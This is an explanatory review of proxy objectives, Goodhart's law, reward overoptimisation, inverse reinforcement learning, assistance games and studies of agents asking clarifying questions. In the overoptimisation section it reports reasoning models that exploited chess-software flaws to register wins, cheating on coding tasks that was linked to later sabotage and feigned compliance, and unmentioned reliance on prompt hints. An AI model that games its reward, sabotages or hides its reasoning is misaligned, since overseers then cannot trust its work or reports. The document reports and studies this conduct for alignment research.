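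Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that people give no state the perfect value of 1 and don't value all states equally. A catastrophic function can then pass the test if and only if β is at least 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states. So a test that tolerates even one error can pass a catastrophic function. For example, suppose an agent at a small railway junction controls two switches, one for each of two approaching trains, and the trains collide if both turn.

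| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four states, but it will still choose the crash. Twenty switches would give over a million states, and an error about one of them would be enough to cause the same kind of failure.

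The risk of catastrophe is lower if people regard some states as perfect. Theorem 4.2 applies when they assign at least three different values to states. A catastrophic function can then pass only if β is at least (n + 1)/|X|, where n is the number of perfect states. Such a function must give the wrong value to every perfect state, since otherwise the agent might settle on one of them, and must also overrate a terrible state. If 50 of 1,000 states are perfect, that takes at least 51 errors. The more states people regard as perfect, the more errors they can tolerate. In a continuous world, however, Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic function will pass however strict the test, because an error can occupy an arbitrarily small region.

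None of this shows that training would produce such an agent. The proofs construct the bad value function by hand, copying people's values and then giving the worst state the top score. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that this function is not natural, and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. For example, an agent that has learned from examples why one collision is bad will probably not regard another as ideal. The likelihood of a catastrophe depends on which value functions training tends to produce. Cross and colleagues suggest that training may favour simple ones, but a function's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it, so this idea doesn't yet yield a probability.

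The theorems establish that a high rate of agreement is not enough to make an agent safe. The test samples states evenly, but a powerful optimiser picks the state with the highest score. It may therefore always choose a wrongly scored state that testers would meet only once in a million trials.

### How big the errors can get

Whether hard optimisation does harm depends a good deal on how large a proxy's errors can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. They model optimisation as keeping only the fraction α of options that score highest on M, and ask what happens to G as α shrinks.

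The answer depends on how quickly extreme values become rare in the tails of two distributions, one for the goal and one for the proxy's error. In a normal distribution, such as people's heights, they become rare very fast. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as personal wealth, enormous values occur occasionally. A phone that miscounts by a few hundred steps a day has thin-tailed errors. But someone can also strap the phone to a washing machine and record 100,000 steps in an evening. If such errors are possible, a hard enough search for a high count will lead to the washing machine rather than a longer walk.

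El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when the goal and the measurement error are independent and both normally distributed, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the selected options falls to zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly. When the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal, the correlation can become negative, so that further optimisation does harm. By their rough estimates, if the overall correlation is 0.9 and the errors are heavy-tailed, selecting more strictly than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14 per cent, and safely picking the top one per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, their formula allows far stricter selection, down to roughly the best option in 50 billion.

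These results assume that the size of the error is independent of how good the option is. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. In the normal case, if the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps improving even as its correlation with the measure vanishes, which the paper calls *benign* Goodhart. The paper also gives an example with heavy-tailed errors where the largest errors tend to occur when the goal is low, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. Oddly, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in that example. So it also matters where the errors occur. The washing machine is a bad case on both counts, because the phone makes its largest error on an evening when its owner hasn't moved.

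*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) applies these findings to general-purpose AI. It treats the harmful regime as a plausible default, because such systems serve goals with many dimensions and a proxy leaves most of these unconstrained. Nobody can check whether a system is in that regime, because measuring the tail of the error would require access to the true goal. The paper concludes that developers can't locate in advance the point where more optimisation becomes harmful, and should limit optimisation as a matter of principle.

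The case for a limit is stronger than the case for the default. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions. Ignorance about the tail is a good reason to be careful, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy.

### Limiting the pressure

One way to set a limit is to have the system pick a good option instead of the best. A *quantilizer*, a design that Taylor proposed in 2016 and that Cross and colleagues recommend exploring, picks at random from a top-scoring fraction of actions. Suppose the assistant takes the weekly plans that people ordinarily follow, ranks them by its proxy and draws one at random from the top tenth. It will choose any given plan at most ten times as often as people do. If one ordinary plan in 10,000 would injure the office worker, at most one in 1,000 of the assistant's plans will, even if the injurious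 plans all score highest on the proxy.

This protection depends on how good the ordinary plans are, and it weakens with repeated use. A risk of one in 1,000 per plan adds up to about one in 20 over 52 weekly plans. The quantilizer also gives up whatever the very best plans would have achieved. Because q is the same quantity as El-Mhamdi and Hoang's α, even the top tenth may be too selective when errors are heavy-tailed and the correlation is 0.9.

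Developers of language models mostly use a penalty instead. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of RLHF, in which training maximises the average score on the reward model minus β × D. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model's answers and those of a reference model, and β is the strength of the penalty, not an error rate. This is the trade-off behind Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' law, with β in place of 1/λ.

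The penalty has a weakness when scores are heavy-tailed. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi, Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that there is then always a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a low penalty and a low true reward. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores a garbled answer at a million, and the reference model gives that answer one time in a million. If training raises its frequency to one in a thousand, the average score goes up by about 1,000, while D is only about 0.006. The other 999 answers in a thousand are no better than before, so the training hasn't been useful, though the penalty has prevented a disaster.

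### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest letting the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility added by a little more of it, divided by the limited resources this uses. If h hours of an activity contribute √h to utility, its sensitivity is 1/(2√h). In the office worker's first week, sensitivity is 0.5 for walking and skilled movement, and about 0.19 for rest and friends.

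Their Theorem 3 states that optimising a proxy built from the most sensitive attributes will increase true utility, as long as the world stays close enough to its starting point and the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it takes from one attribute only to add to another. The person then looks at the new situation and chooses a proxy again. She can repeat this until the most sensitive attribute outside the proxy matters as much as those inside it.

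The office worker is therefore right to count only walking and skilled movement at the start. Once she reaches four hours of each activity, all four sensitivities are 0.25 and she should stop. If she waits to review the plan until she has no rest or time with friends left, she is too late, so she has to review it often relative to how fast the assistant changes her life. She also needs the assistant to be efficient. If it could throw away hours of her rest for an extra minute of walking, it might do harm at once, and in the worst case the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

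A refinement of the method reaches the best possible state by using a proxy that covers only the most and least sensitive attributes and requiring the robot to leave the rest alone. For example, the assistant might first split eight hours evenly between walking and rest, then split another eight between skilled movement and friends, giving her four hours of each.

Neth objects that this requires too much. To choose the right attributes, a person must measure all of them and know how much each one matters at the moment. If she could do that, she would hardly need a proxy. He prefers a more modest strategy, "chill optimization", in which the system pursues the best available proxy until things seem to be getting worse. The person then only needs to be able to tell whether things are getting better or worse. This strategy doesn't guarantee any improvement, but it avoids the long decline that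 Theorem 1 describes.

Neth concedes that even a sense of direction can be hard to get. A proxy's effects may be slow to appear and hard to distinguish from the effects of other things. A neglected friend may not complain until the autumn. If the office worker feels worse in March, the reason could be the new plan or a bad month at work. The strategy also assumes that the system will let people switch it off.

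### Overoptimisation in language models

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimising GPT-3 language models against a reward model. As Wang and colleagues summarise the results, the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward widened along a predictable curve as optimisation went on. With enough optimisation, the score kept rising while the quality of the answers fell. Wang and colleagues call this a structural guarantee for any objective that compresses what people want. That claim goes further than the evidence, since El-Mhamdi and his co-authors describe cases in which an imperfect measure stays useful however strongly it is optimised.

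Still, the pattern has appeared in many other settings, and the survey describes a number of them. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar decline in methods that learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model. The decline sometimes began before the model had gone through its training data once. Khalaf and colleagues studied methods that involve no further training, such as generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. They showed that an initial improvement followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of these methods.

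Better evaluators help less than one might hope. Some recent reward models write out their reasoning before they give a score, and on validation tasks they beat models that give only a score. When developers use them to train another model, the advantage shrinks and often reverses. Average accuracy on a test is a poor guide to how well a reward model will judge the answers that strong optimisation finds. Combining several reward models substantially reduces the problem, according to Coste and colleagues, presumably because they are less likely to all overrate the same answer.

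Wolf and colleagues tried something close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy by retraining the reward model on new human feedback between rounds of training. This slowed overoptimisation, but each round brought a smaller gain than the last.

Models that reason at length can also cheat instead of doing the task as intended. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Bondarenko and colleagues told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess engine. Once the models judged the engine too strong to beat by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win. Cheating on one kind of task may also lead to other misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues linked models' learning to cheat on coding tasks during realistic training to later sabotage and feigned compliance.

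Some shortcuts are harder to spot than cheating at chess, which anyone can see by looking at the board. The survey also reports that reinforcement learning can make reasoning models rely more on hints in a prompt without a matching increase in how often they mention doing so. Someone who reads her assistant's explanations to check whether its plan still serves her may therefore find nothing wrong with them.

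## Can an AI infer the goal from what a person does?

The office worker can't write a formula for a good week, but she makes choices every day that reflect what she cares about. An assistant could watch those choices and work out which goal would explain them, instead of focusing on her step count. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. Quanta Magazine traces the method to work that the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell began in 1998 and later refined with Andrew Ng.

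### From a choice to a probability

Suppose the assistant considers only two possible goals, skilled movement and rest, and assigns them equal probability. On Friday the office worker goes to a dance class instead of staying at home. The class is worth one unit more to her than the evening at home if her goal is skilled movement, and one unit less if her goal is rest.

The assistant also needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the logistic rule that developers use to fit reward models, under which people mostly pick the better option but sometimes don't. Someone who wants skilled movement then chooses the class with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 0.73, and someone who wants rest chooses it with probability 0.27. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she wants skilled movement is now

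(0.50 × 0.73) / (0.50 × 0.73 + 0.50 × 0.27) = 0.73.

One choice has raised it from 0.50 to 0.73. A second similar choice would raise it to 0.88, and five such choices in total would raise it to 0.99.

These numbers depend on how reliable the assistant considers her choices. If it assumes she chooses almost at random, and so divides every difference in value by ten before applying the rule, the same class moves the probability only to 0.52. In real applications people act in sequences, so the AI also needs a model of where each action leads. An hour at the gym may be dull in itself but still be the best choice for someone who wants to climb in the summer.

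More observation can clear up some of the remaining doubt. The office worker may have gone out for the dancing or because a friend was going, and seeing whether the worker still goes out when the friend is away would help show which. In 2016 Amin and Singh showed that if people choose optimally, watching them in a wide enough range of environments resolves such ambiguities.

### A skipped session

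However, people don't choose optimally. Suppose the office worker skips Thursday's training session and spends the evening on the sofa. She may have preferred to rest. She may have wanted to train but lacked the willpower to leave the house. Or her knee may have hurt, in which case staying in was best for her fitness. A good assistant would leave her alone in the first case, get a friend to pick her up next time in the second, and find her a physiotherapist in the third.

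The injury is a fact about her circumstances, and the assistant might discover it by noticing that she avoids running but still swims. Love of rest and weak will are harder to tell apart. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that no amount of observed behaviour can distinguish them without further assumptions.

They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her *planner*. The planner contains all her reasoning, biases and lapses, and it turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. A year of skipped sessions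 is therefore equally compatible with a love of rest and with a passion for training that never affects what she does.

More data doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They also apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to an agent that can't rule out any reward function. Whatever the agent does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

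Weak will can leave traces in what a person does. Someone who wants to train but expects to skip it may pay for Thursday's class on Monday, which someone who simply prefers rest has no reason to do. This is good evidence, but only if the assistant assumes that people pay in advance to commit themselves. Otherwise, the person might just enjoy paying for classes. Evans and colleagues inferred biases and preferences together by assuming that the biases took particular forms, such as giving too little weight to the future.

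### Why simpler explanations don't help

The idea that she enjoys paying for classes she never attends seems contrived, but telling the AI to prefer the simplest explanation would not reliably exclude absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that specifies it. Any pair (p, R) that fits her behaviour can be run to generate that behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Several absurd pairs come close to this minimum. In one, she wants nothing and simply behaves as she does. In another, she gets one point for whatever she does and none for anything else, so she never makes a mistake.

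A sensible pair must also record where she falls short of her goals and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need many such details, so a preference for simplicity favours the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair had the shortest code.

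Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If an explanation pairs a goal with a way of pursuing it, reversing the signs of both gives another explanation that is about equally long and predicts exactly the same behaviour. For example, a woman who pursues her health fairly well could also be described as wanting to be ill and being bad at it.

Nobody would take the second description seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who judge each other's motives must share *normative assumptions* that they haven't learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The result still allows an AI to infer goals, but someone has to supply such assumptions and can't use the data to check whether they are right.

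### Goals the AI knows it doesn't know

An AI that can't be sure of the goal might at least take its uncertainty into account. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized this idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an *assistance game*. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn what the human wants, and she has a reason to teach it.

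The robot treats both instructions and actions as evidence of the person's goal. When Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger games of this type in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the simulated human chose some actions to teach the robot. For example, the office worker might pick the most energetic class on offer to get her point across, even though she would rather take a gentler one. The assistant has to recognise that she chose the class to teach it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot should conclude from an action depends on the human's whole strategy.

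A robot that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let her decide. Quanta Magazine describes a robot that could book an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet or leave the decision to her. It estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. If every value is equally likely, she will accept the room 60 per cent of the time and gain 30 on average when she does. Letting her decide is therefore worth 18, compared with 10 for booking straight away. Russell and his collaborators proved that in general a robot will leave such a decision to the human, even when she might switch it off, unless it is certain what she would do.

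The advantage depends on Harriet choosing well, and it disappears when the robot becomes confident. If the robot estimates the room's value at between +5 and +60, it calculates no gain from consulting her, even if that estimate is badly wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended this approach to written objectives in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The robot treats the reward function it is given as a proxy and infers a range of reward functions the designer might have intended. The inference assumes, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states explicitly, that designers tend to choose a proxy that produces the behaviour they want in the training environment.

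Suppose the office worker chose her step count as a target while living in a flat city. She would have taken the same walks there whether she wanted just to walk more or to walk more without hurting her knee, so the assistant can't tell which she meant. On a mountain holiday, a long descent would serve the first goal but could hurt her knee. An assistant using inverse reward design avoids options whose value is this uncertain, so it would suggest the valley path.

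That caution would also keep her from a first climbing lesson, since nothing in her past shows whether she would like it. And the method relies too much on an untested instruction, because she typed "healthy and fit" without seeing what an assistant would do with it.

### When the true goal isn't on the list

A goal that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the person does. Suppose the assistant considers only walking and rest as possible goals, but the office worker goes out in the evenings to see her friends. Each evening out counts one unit for walking and one unit against rest. After five evenings, the assistant is 99 per cent sure that she wants to walk, so it has no more reason to consult her and starts planning solitary walks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Milli and colleagues showing that a wrong model of someone's reward function can lead to disastrous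 decisions made with high confidence.

A language model can lengthen the list of goals to consider. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the model proposes preferences that might explain someone's actions and estimates how likely each action would be under each preference. The system then uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each preference. Language models are trained on many explanations of why people do things, so they probably reflect many of the usual normative assumptions, which will fit an unusual person less well.

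*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the deeper objection that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. If Friday's dance class and dinner are on a par in Chang's sense, every candidate utility function is wrong. This probably matters little on an ordinary Friday, but it matters more if the assistant takes hesitation over a career change as evidence that the options are nearly equal. Most of these models also assume that the goal stays fixed, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that people's goals can shift considerably over months of use.

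### A test with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Researchers had previously solved assistance games only in toy settings with around ten or twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in a version of the block-building game Minecraft. In the game, a person builds a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions while an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help.

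A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because its early attempts to place blocks were usually wrong and lost it points. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated working out the goal from acting on it. Their system predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, then searches for useful actions. With a simulated human, it built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper cut them only to 241. Real participants gave the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained one and 4.0 for a human expert. If the new assistant built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

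The result depended on a good model of how people build. Simulated humans that acted almost optimally finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, whereas real people finished 25 per cent. These simulations also predicted people's actions poorly. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combined planning with imitation of real players, based on just 18 recorded sessions by five people.

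A house is a much easier goal to infer than a healthy life. The person can see a complete plan of the house and notice a misplaced block immediately. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the true goal always resembled ones the assistant had trained on. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to chat assistants by having one language model play a user with a task described in words. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) does something similar, mainly to decide when an assistant should ask a question.

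### Predicting choices from a person's history

Language models can also infer what people want from records of what they have done. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74 per cent of each person's choices in new pairs when given the 13 choices, and 71 per cent when given the written instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy it achieved with the instructions.

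Instructions written by an AI facing the same lotteries worked about as well as the choices, so words could have been enough, but people had trouble writing good instructions. When they had to pick one of the two agents, they also chose the more accurate one no more often than chance.

Lotteries have few details, and their outcomes don't take a year to arrive. More importantly, predicting a choice is different from identifying the goal behind it, and an agent in this experiment gets credit for predicting a mistake. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) trained a model on 1,800 hours of screen use by 20 people to predict what each would do next, and it clearly beat simpler methods. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for a perfect predictor, so an assistant that predicted every skipped session still couldn't determine from that whether to call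 the physiotherapist.

Attempts to infer preferences from chat histories have had mixed results. *CUPID* (2025) tested whether language models could infer from a user's earlier conversations which preference applied to a new request. No model scored above 60 per cent on a measure that combines finding the right details with leaving out wrong ones, and most scored under 50 per cent. Their errors included relying on common sense instead of the user's history, and inventing preferences. Newer models may do better.

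In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a bot for a month, then had an AI fill in a 57-item questionnaire about each person's values. The AI's answers agreed moderately with the participants' own, but it overrated independence and underrated tradition, possibly because people seldom mention customs they take for granted. The office worker, for example, might never tell a chatbot how much Thursday dinners with her parents matter to her.

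### Adding the person's own account

Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) show more directly what behaviour doesn't reveal about people's long-term goals. In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, they tested Tempo, a system that took screenshots of 14 people's computers for a week. A language model grouped the screenshots into actions, then activities, then "strivings", a psychologist's term for pursuits that people keep returning to. Participants had also answered twelve questions about their circumstances and priorities. They rated the strivings without knowing which version of the system had produced them.

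Participants rated 80 per cent of the full system's strivings as accurate, meaning grounded in what they had done, and 79 per cent when the system didn't have their answers to the twelve questions. They said 87 per cent of the strivings reflected their priorities when the system had their answers, but 73 per cent when it didn't. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument well, because a person's own account added little to the description of her behaviour and more to its interpretation. The study had only 14 participants, so the exact figures don't mean much.

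The self-descriptions could also mislead the system, which gave some of them too much weight. One participant had to object that they were not moving into software engineering. Being watched changed people's behaviour, too. One participant blocked WhatsApp for the week. The screenshots showed little of people's health and relationships, which would be most of what the office worker wants help with. Several participants accepted flattering descriptions without checking the evidence, so high ratings don't prove that the system found their real goals.

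An AI can also use other kinds of evidence to work out which behaviour to count as a mistake. Scott Niekum's group at the University of Texas at Austin gave robots demonstrations ranked from worst to best. The robots could then look for what became more common as the demonstrations improved, and learn to do better than the people they had watched. The office worker could rank her weeks in the same way. If she usually ranked the weeks with skipped sessions last, weak will would become a more likely explanation than love of rest, assuming her judgement on Sunday is better than her choice on Thursday.

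She could also correct the assistant's conclusions. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a method that states inferred preferences in ordinary language so that people can edit them. Their feedback sometimes made predictions more accurate, and it consistently made people more willing to endorse the result. Tempo allowed similar corrections and applied them to later inferences. But one participant could see that an inferred goal was wrong and still couldn't replace it, explaining that "I don't really know what the goal is myself". This participant wanted the system to suggest a few alternatives.

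## Can an AI find out the goal by asking?

An assistant that is unsure what its user wants can ask her. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how much the assistant can trust her answer and whether the answer could change its plans.

Suppose the assistant is planning the office worker's Saturday. It puts the probability that she wants an active day at 0.7 and the probability that she wants to rest at 0.3. A plan that suits her is worth 10 and one that doesn't is worth −10. If the assistant plans an active day without asking, the expected value is

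0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4.

If it asks first and her answer is always right, the expected value is 10, so asking adds 6. Decision theorists call this gain the *value of information*. The assistant should ask when the gain outweighs the burden of interrupting her.

If her answers are right only 80 per cent of the time, following them gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6, and the question is worth 2. By Bayes' theorem, an answer of "rest" then raises the probability that she wants to rest from 0.30 to 0.63, which is enough to change the plan. If her answers are right 70 per cent of the time, the probability rises only to 0.50, so neither plan is better and the question is worth nothing. At 60 per cent it rises to 0.39, and the assistant would plan an active day whatever she said.

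Asking again helps only if her errors are independent. If she answers three times, and each answer independently has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the majority answer is right 78 per cent of the time, which raises the expected value to 5.7. Errors caused by inattention may be independent, but someone who is mistaken about what she wants will probably make the same mistake each time.

### When part of an instruction is missing

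Questions should therefore work best for facts the user already knows, such as the office worker's bad knee, and most tests of AI agents concern facts of this kind. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took fully specified tasks in software repair, office work and the use of online tools, and created 285 incomplete tasks by removing one or two pieces of information from each instruction. The missing information could be the goal (what to produce), a constraint (such as a budget), an input (which file to use) or the context (such as what some jargon means). The agents could question a simulated user, a language model that had the original instruction and the removed text.

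Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on all 100 tool-use tasks when it had full instructions, on 47 per cent when information was missing, and on 78 per cent when information was missing but it could ask questions. A task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. The size of the drop partly reflects how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that this model and two others could already do, and half of the incomplete versions were ones on which agents had always failed in trials. The more informative result is that asking made up for more than half of the loss but not all of it, even though the user had every answer.

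How much asking helped depended on what was missing. When context was missing, Opus 4.5 succeeded 92 per cent of the time without asking, and asking did not improve on that. When a constraint was missing, asking raised success from 37 to 78 per cent. Training can give a model general knowledge, but not a constraint such as one person's budget.

Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording could be harder for agents to handle than missing information. If an instruction mentioned "the file" without specifying which one, agents often made a confident wrong guess. When the detail was left out completely, they sometimes realized they needed to ask. "Healthy and fit" is vague in this way, and it sounds like an instruction that an assistant could start working on.

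The models differed in how readily they asked. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97 per cent of attempts and gained 32 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained just as much while asking in 73 per cent. The description of the user also affected how much Sonnet 4.5 asked and gained. When Pu and colleagues told it that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its average score for partial progress rose by 26 points. When they told it that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 17 points. It is hard to say which is better without knowing how much the executive's time is worth, which the study doesn't estimate.

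Agents have more trouble when users only hint at what they want. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on planning trips for a simulated traveller with a hidden list of preferences. A traveller who wanted a direct flight, for example, would say that their schedule was always packed. On average, the models' answers met all of the traveller's preferences only 20 per cent of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best at drawing out preferences, found 26 per cent of them by asking, and only about a quarter of its messages to the traveller touched on a real preference.

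GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71 when it could propose several flights or hotels instead of one. Some of that rise is automatic, because Qian and colleagues counted only the best option in each set, which a real traveller would still have to recognise.

### How long a question stays useful

An answer is worth less once the agent has already acted on a guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

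V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

V(t) is the value of an answer that arrives at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If the agent can't undo those actions, the answer can improve only its later actions.

Gulati and colleagues measured the effect of timing by taking 84 of the incomplete tasks from LHAW and supplying the missing information themselves at set points in each run. On tool-use tasks with a missing goal, agents succeeded 78 per cent of the time if they received the information 10 per cent of the way through, nearly as often as with full instructions. They succeeded 50 per cent of the time if they received it at 30 per cent, and after 70 per cent it made no difference. Agents that never received it succeeded 40 per cent of the time. Information about missing inputs lost its value more gradually, perhaps because an agent can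 sometimes find the right file by looking around.

These tasks took between 6 and 20 actions, so 10 per cent of the way through was the first or second action. The result for goals therefore roughly means that an agent should know what it is supposed to produce before it starts. This result rests on only 18 combinations of task and model. The claim in the paper's abstract is stronger, that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but the results for software repair contradict it. In those tasks, agents that learned the goal 90 per cent of the way through succeeded 71 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those that never learned it.

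Left to themselves, the models asked late or not at all. In 100 office-work sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52, on average 43 per cent of the way through, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time for any kind of missing information. However, they identified the best time to ask about goals mainly from the tool-use tasks. On the office tasks, supplying the goal at any point made little difference because the agents usually failed anyway.

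How quickly the office worker's answers become less useful depends on what the assistant has committed her to. If it learns in June that she would rather dance than run, it can easily change next week's plan, but it can't give her back the five months of Saturdays she has spent or a race entry fee she has paid.

### Users who misspeak and change their minds

Real users also say things they don't mean, and they get tired of questions. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) built simulated users who do both. The users' opening requests might leave out a requirement or state it wrongly. Each question used up some of a user's limited patience, and a rejected proposal used up more. The users could also change what they wanted without saying so, sometimes because the agent's question had made them reconsider.

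With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent, asking raised success on a retailer's customer-service tasks from 50 to 68 per cent, and the best method raised it to 72 per cent. The gains were much smaller on a shopping website, where the agent succeeded 53 per cent of the time without asking, 55 per cent when it simply asked, and 58 per cent with the best method. When the agent simply asked on the shopping website, only 36 per cent of its questions were about a requirement it hadn't yet discovered. Zhang and colleagues suggest that asking matters more for the retailer's tasks because the agent changes records, such as orders, so a misunderstanding does more damage.

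They also examined 16,596 sessions from a commercial AI agent platform. In 23.7 per cent of the sessions on which two judges strictly agreed, what the user said didn't match what they wanted. Those sessions took more steps and received lower ratings. The platform is anonymous and its data are private, so outsiders can't check the figure, but the figure suggests that such mismatches are common outside the laboratory.

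Most simulated users have an advantage over real ones because they start with a complete goal. In LHAW the user has the missing text, and in UserBench it has a list of preferences. Even Zhang and colleagues' users move from one complete goal to another, because the researchers need a definite correct outcome to score against. In the Saturday example, these users resemble a person who always answers correctly once she understands the question. The tests show how well agents collect facts like the bad knee and the Thursday dinners, but they show little about what happens when the user hasn't worked out the answer.

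### Asking real people

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test with 388 people. GPT-4 spent five minutes finding out what some of them thought about one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, it asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up difficult cases for people to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences or, for the articles, labelled examples from an existing collection. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgements of new cases.

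GPT-4's questions and invented cases often led to better predictions than the paragraphs or the labelled examples, and participants reported that answering took less effort. They also said the exchange had raised considerations they hadn't thought of. The office worker might write a paragraph about her views on rest without considering whether she would want to skip a class after a sleepless night, but an invented case can prompt her to consider it. Still, Li and colleagues tested the predictions against what people said in the same session, so their results can't show whether people would stand by those answers months later.

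### When people need an example or an explanation

People find some questions hard to answer because they don't yet know enough about the subject. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a first-time buyer of hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread. Asking which depth she prefers is useless until she knows what lug depth does.

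Saracay and colleagues borrow a distinction from information economics. For *search* features, such as price, people already know what they want, so asking them is enough. For *experience* features, they need to see or try some options before they can tell. For *credence* features, such as the choice between two technical fabrics, they need an explanation. The office worker can say which evenings she is free, but she may have to watch a few dance styles before she has a favourite. To decide whether to strengthen her thighs before taking up hill walking, she needs someone to explain what that would do for her knee.

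Saracay and colleagues tested this idea on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. People stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 per cent after getting an explanation. The researchers say that this help "unlocked" a preference, but they counted any written answer, including one the person might have made up to get on with the task.

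They also built a benchmark in which simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books become aware of a preference only after the right kind of help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94 per cent of the time when it was given every preference at the start, but only 28 per cent of the time when it had to learn them in up to five turns of conversation. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57 per cent of the time when questions alone could bring out every preference, and 28 per cent when some preferences needed examples or explanations. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but hardly ever explained anything. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said.

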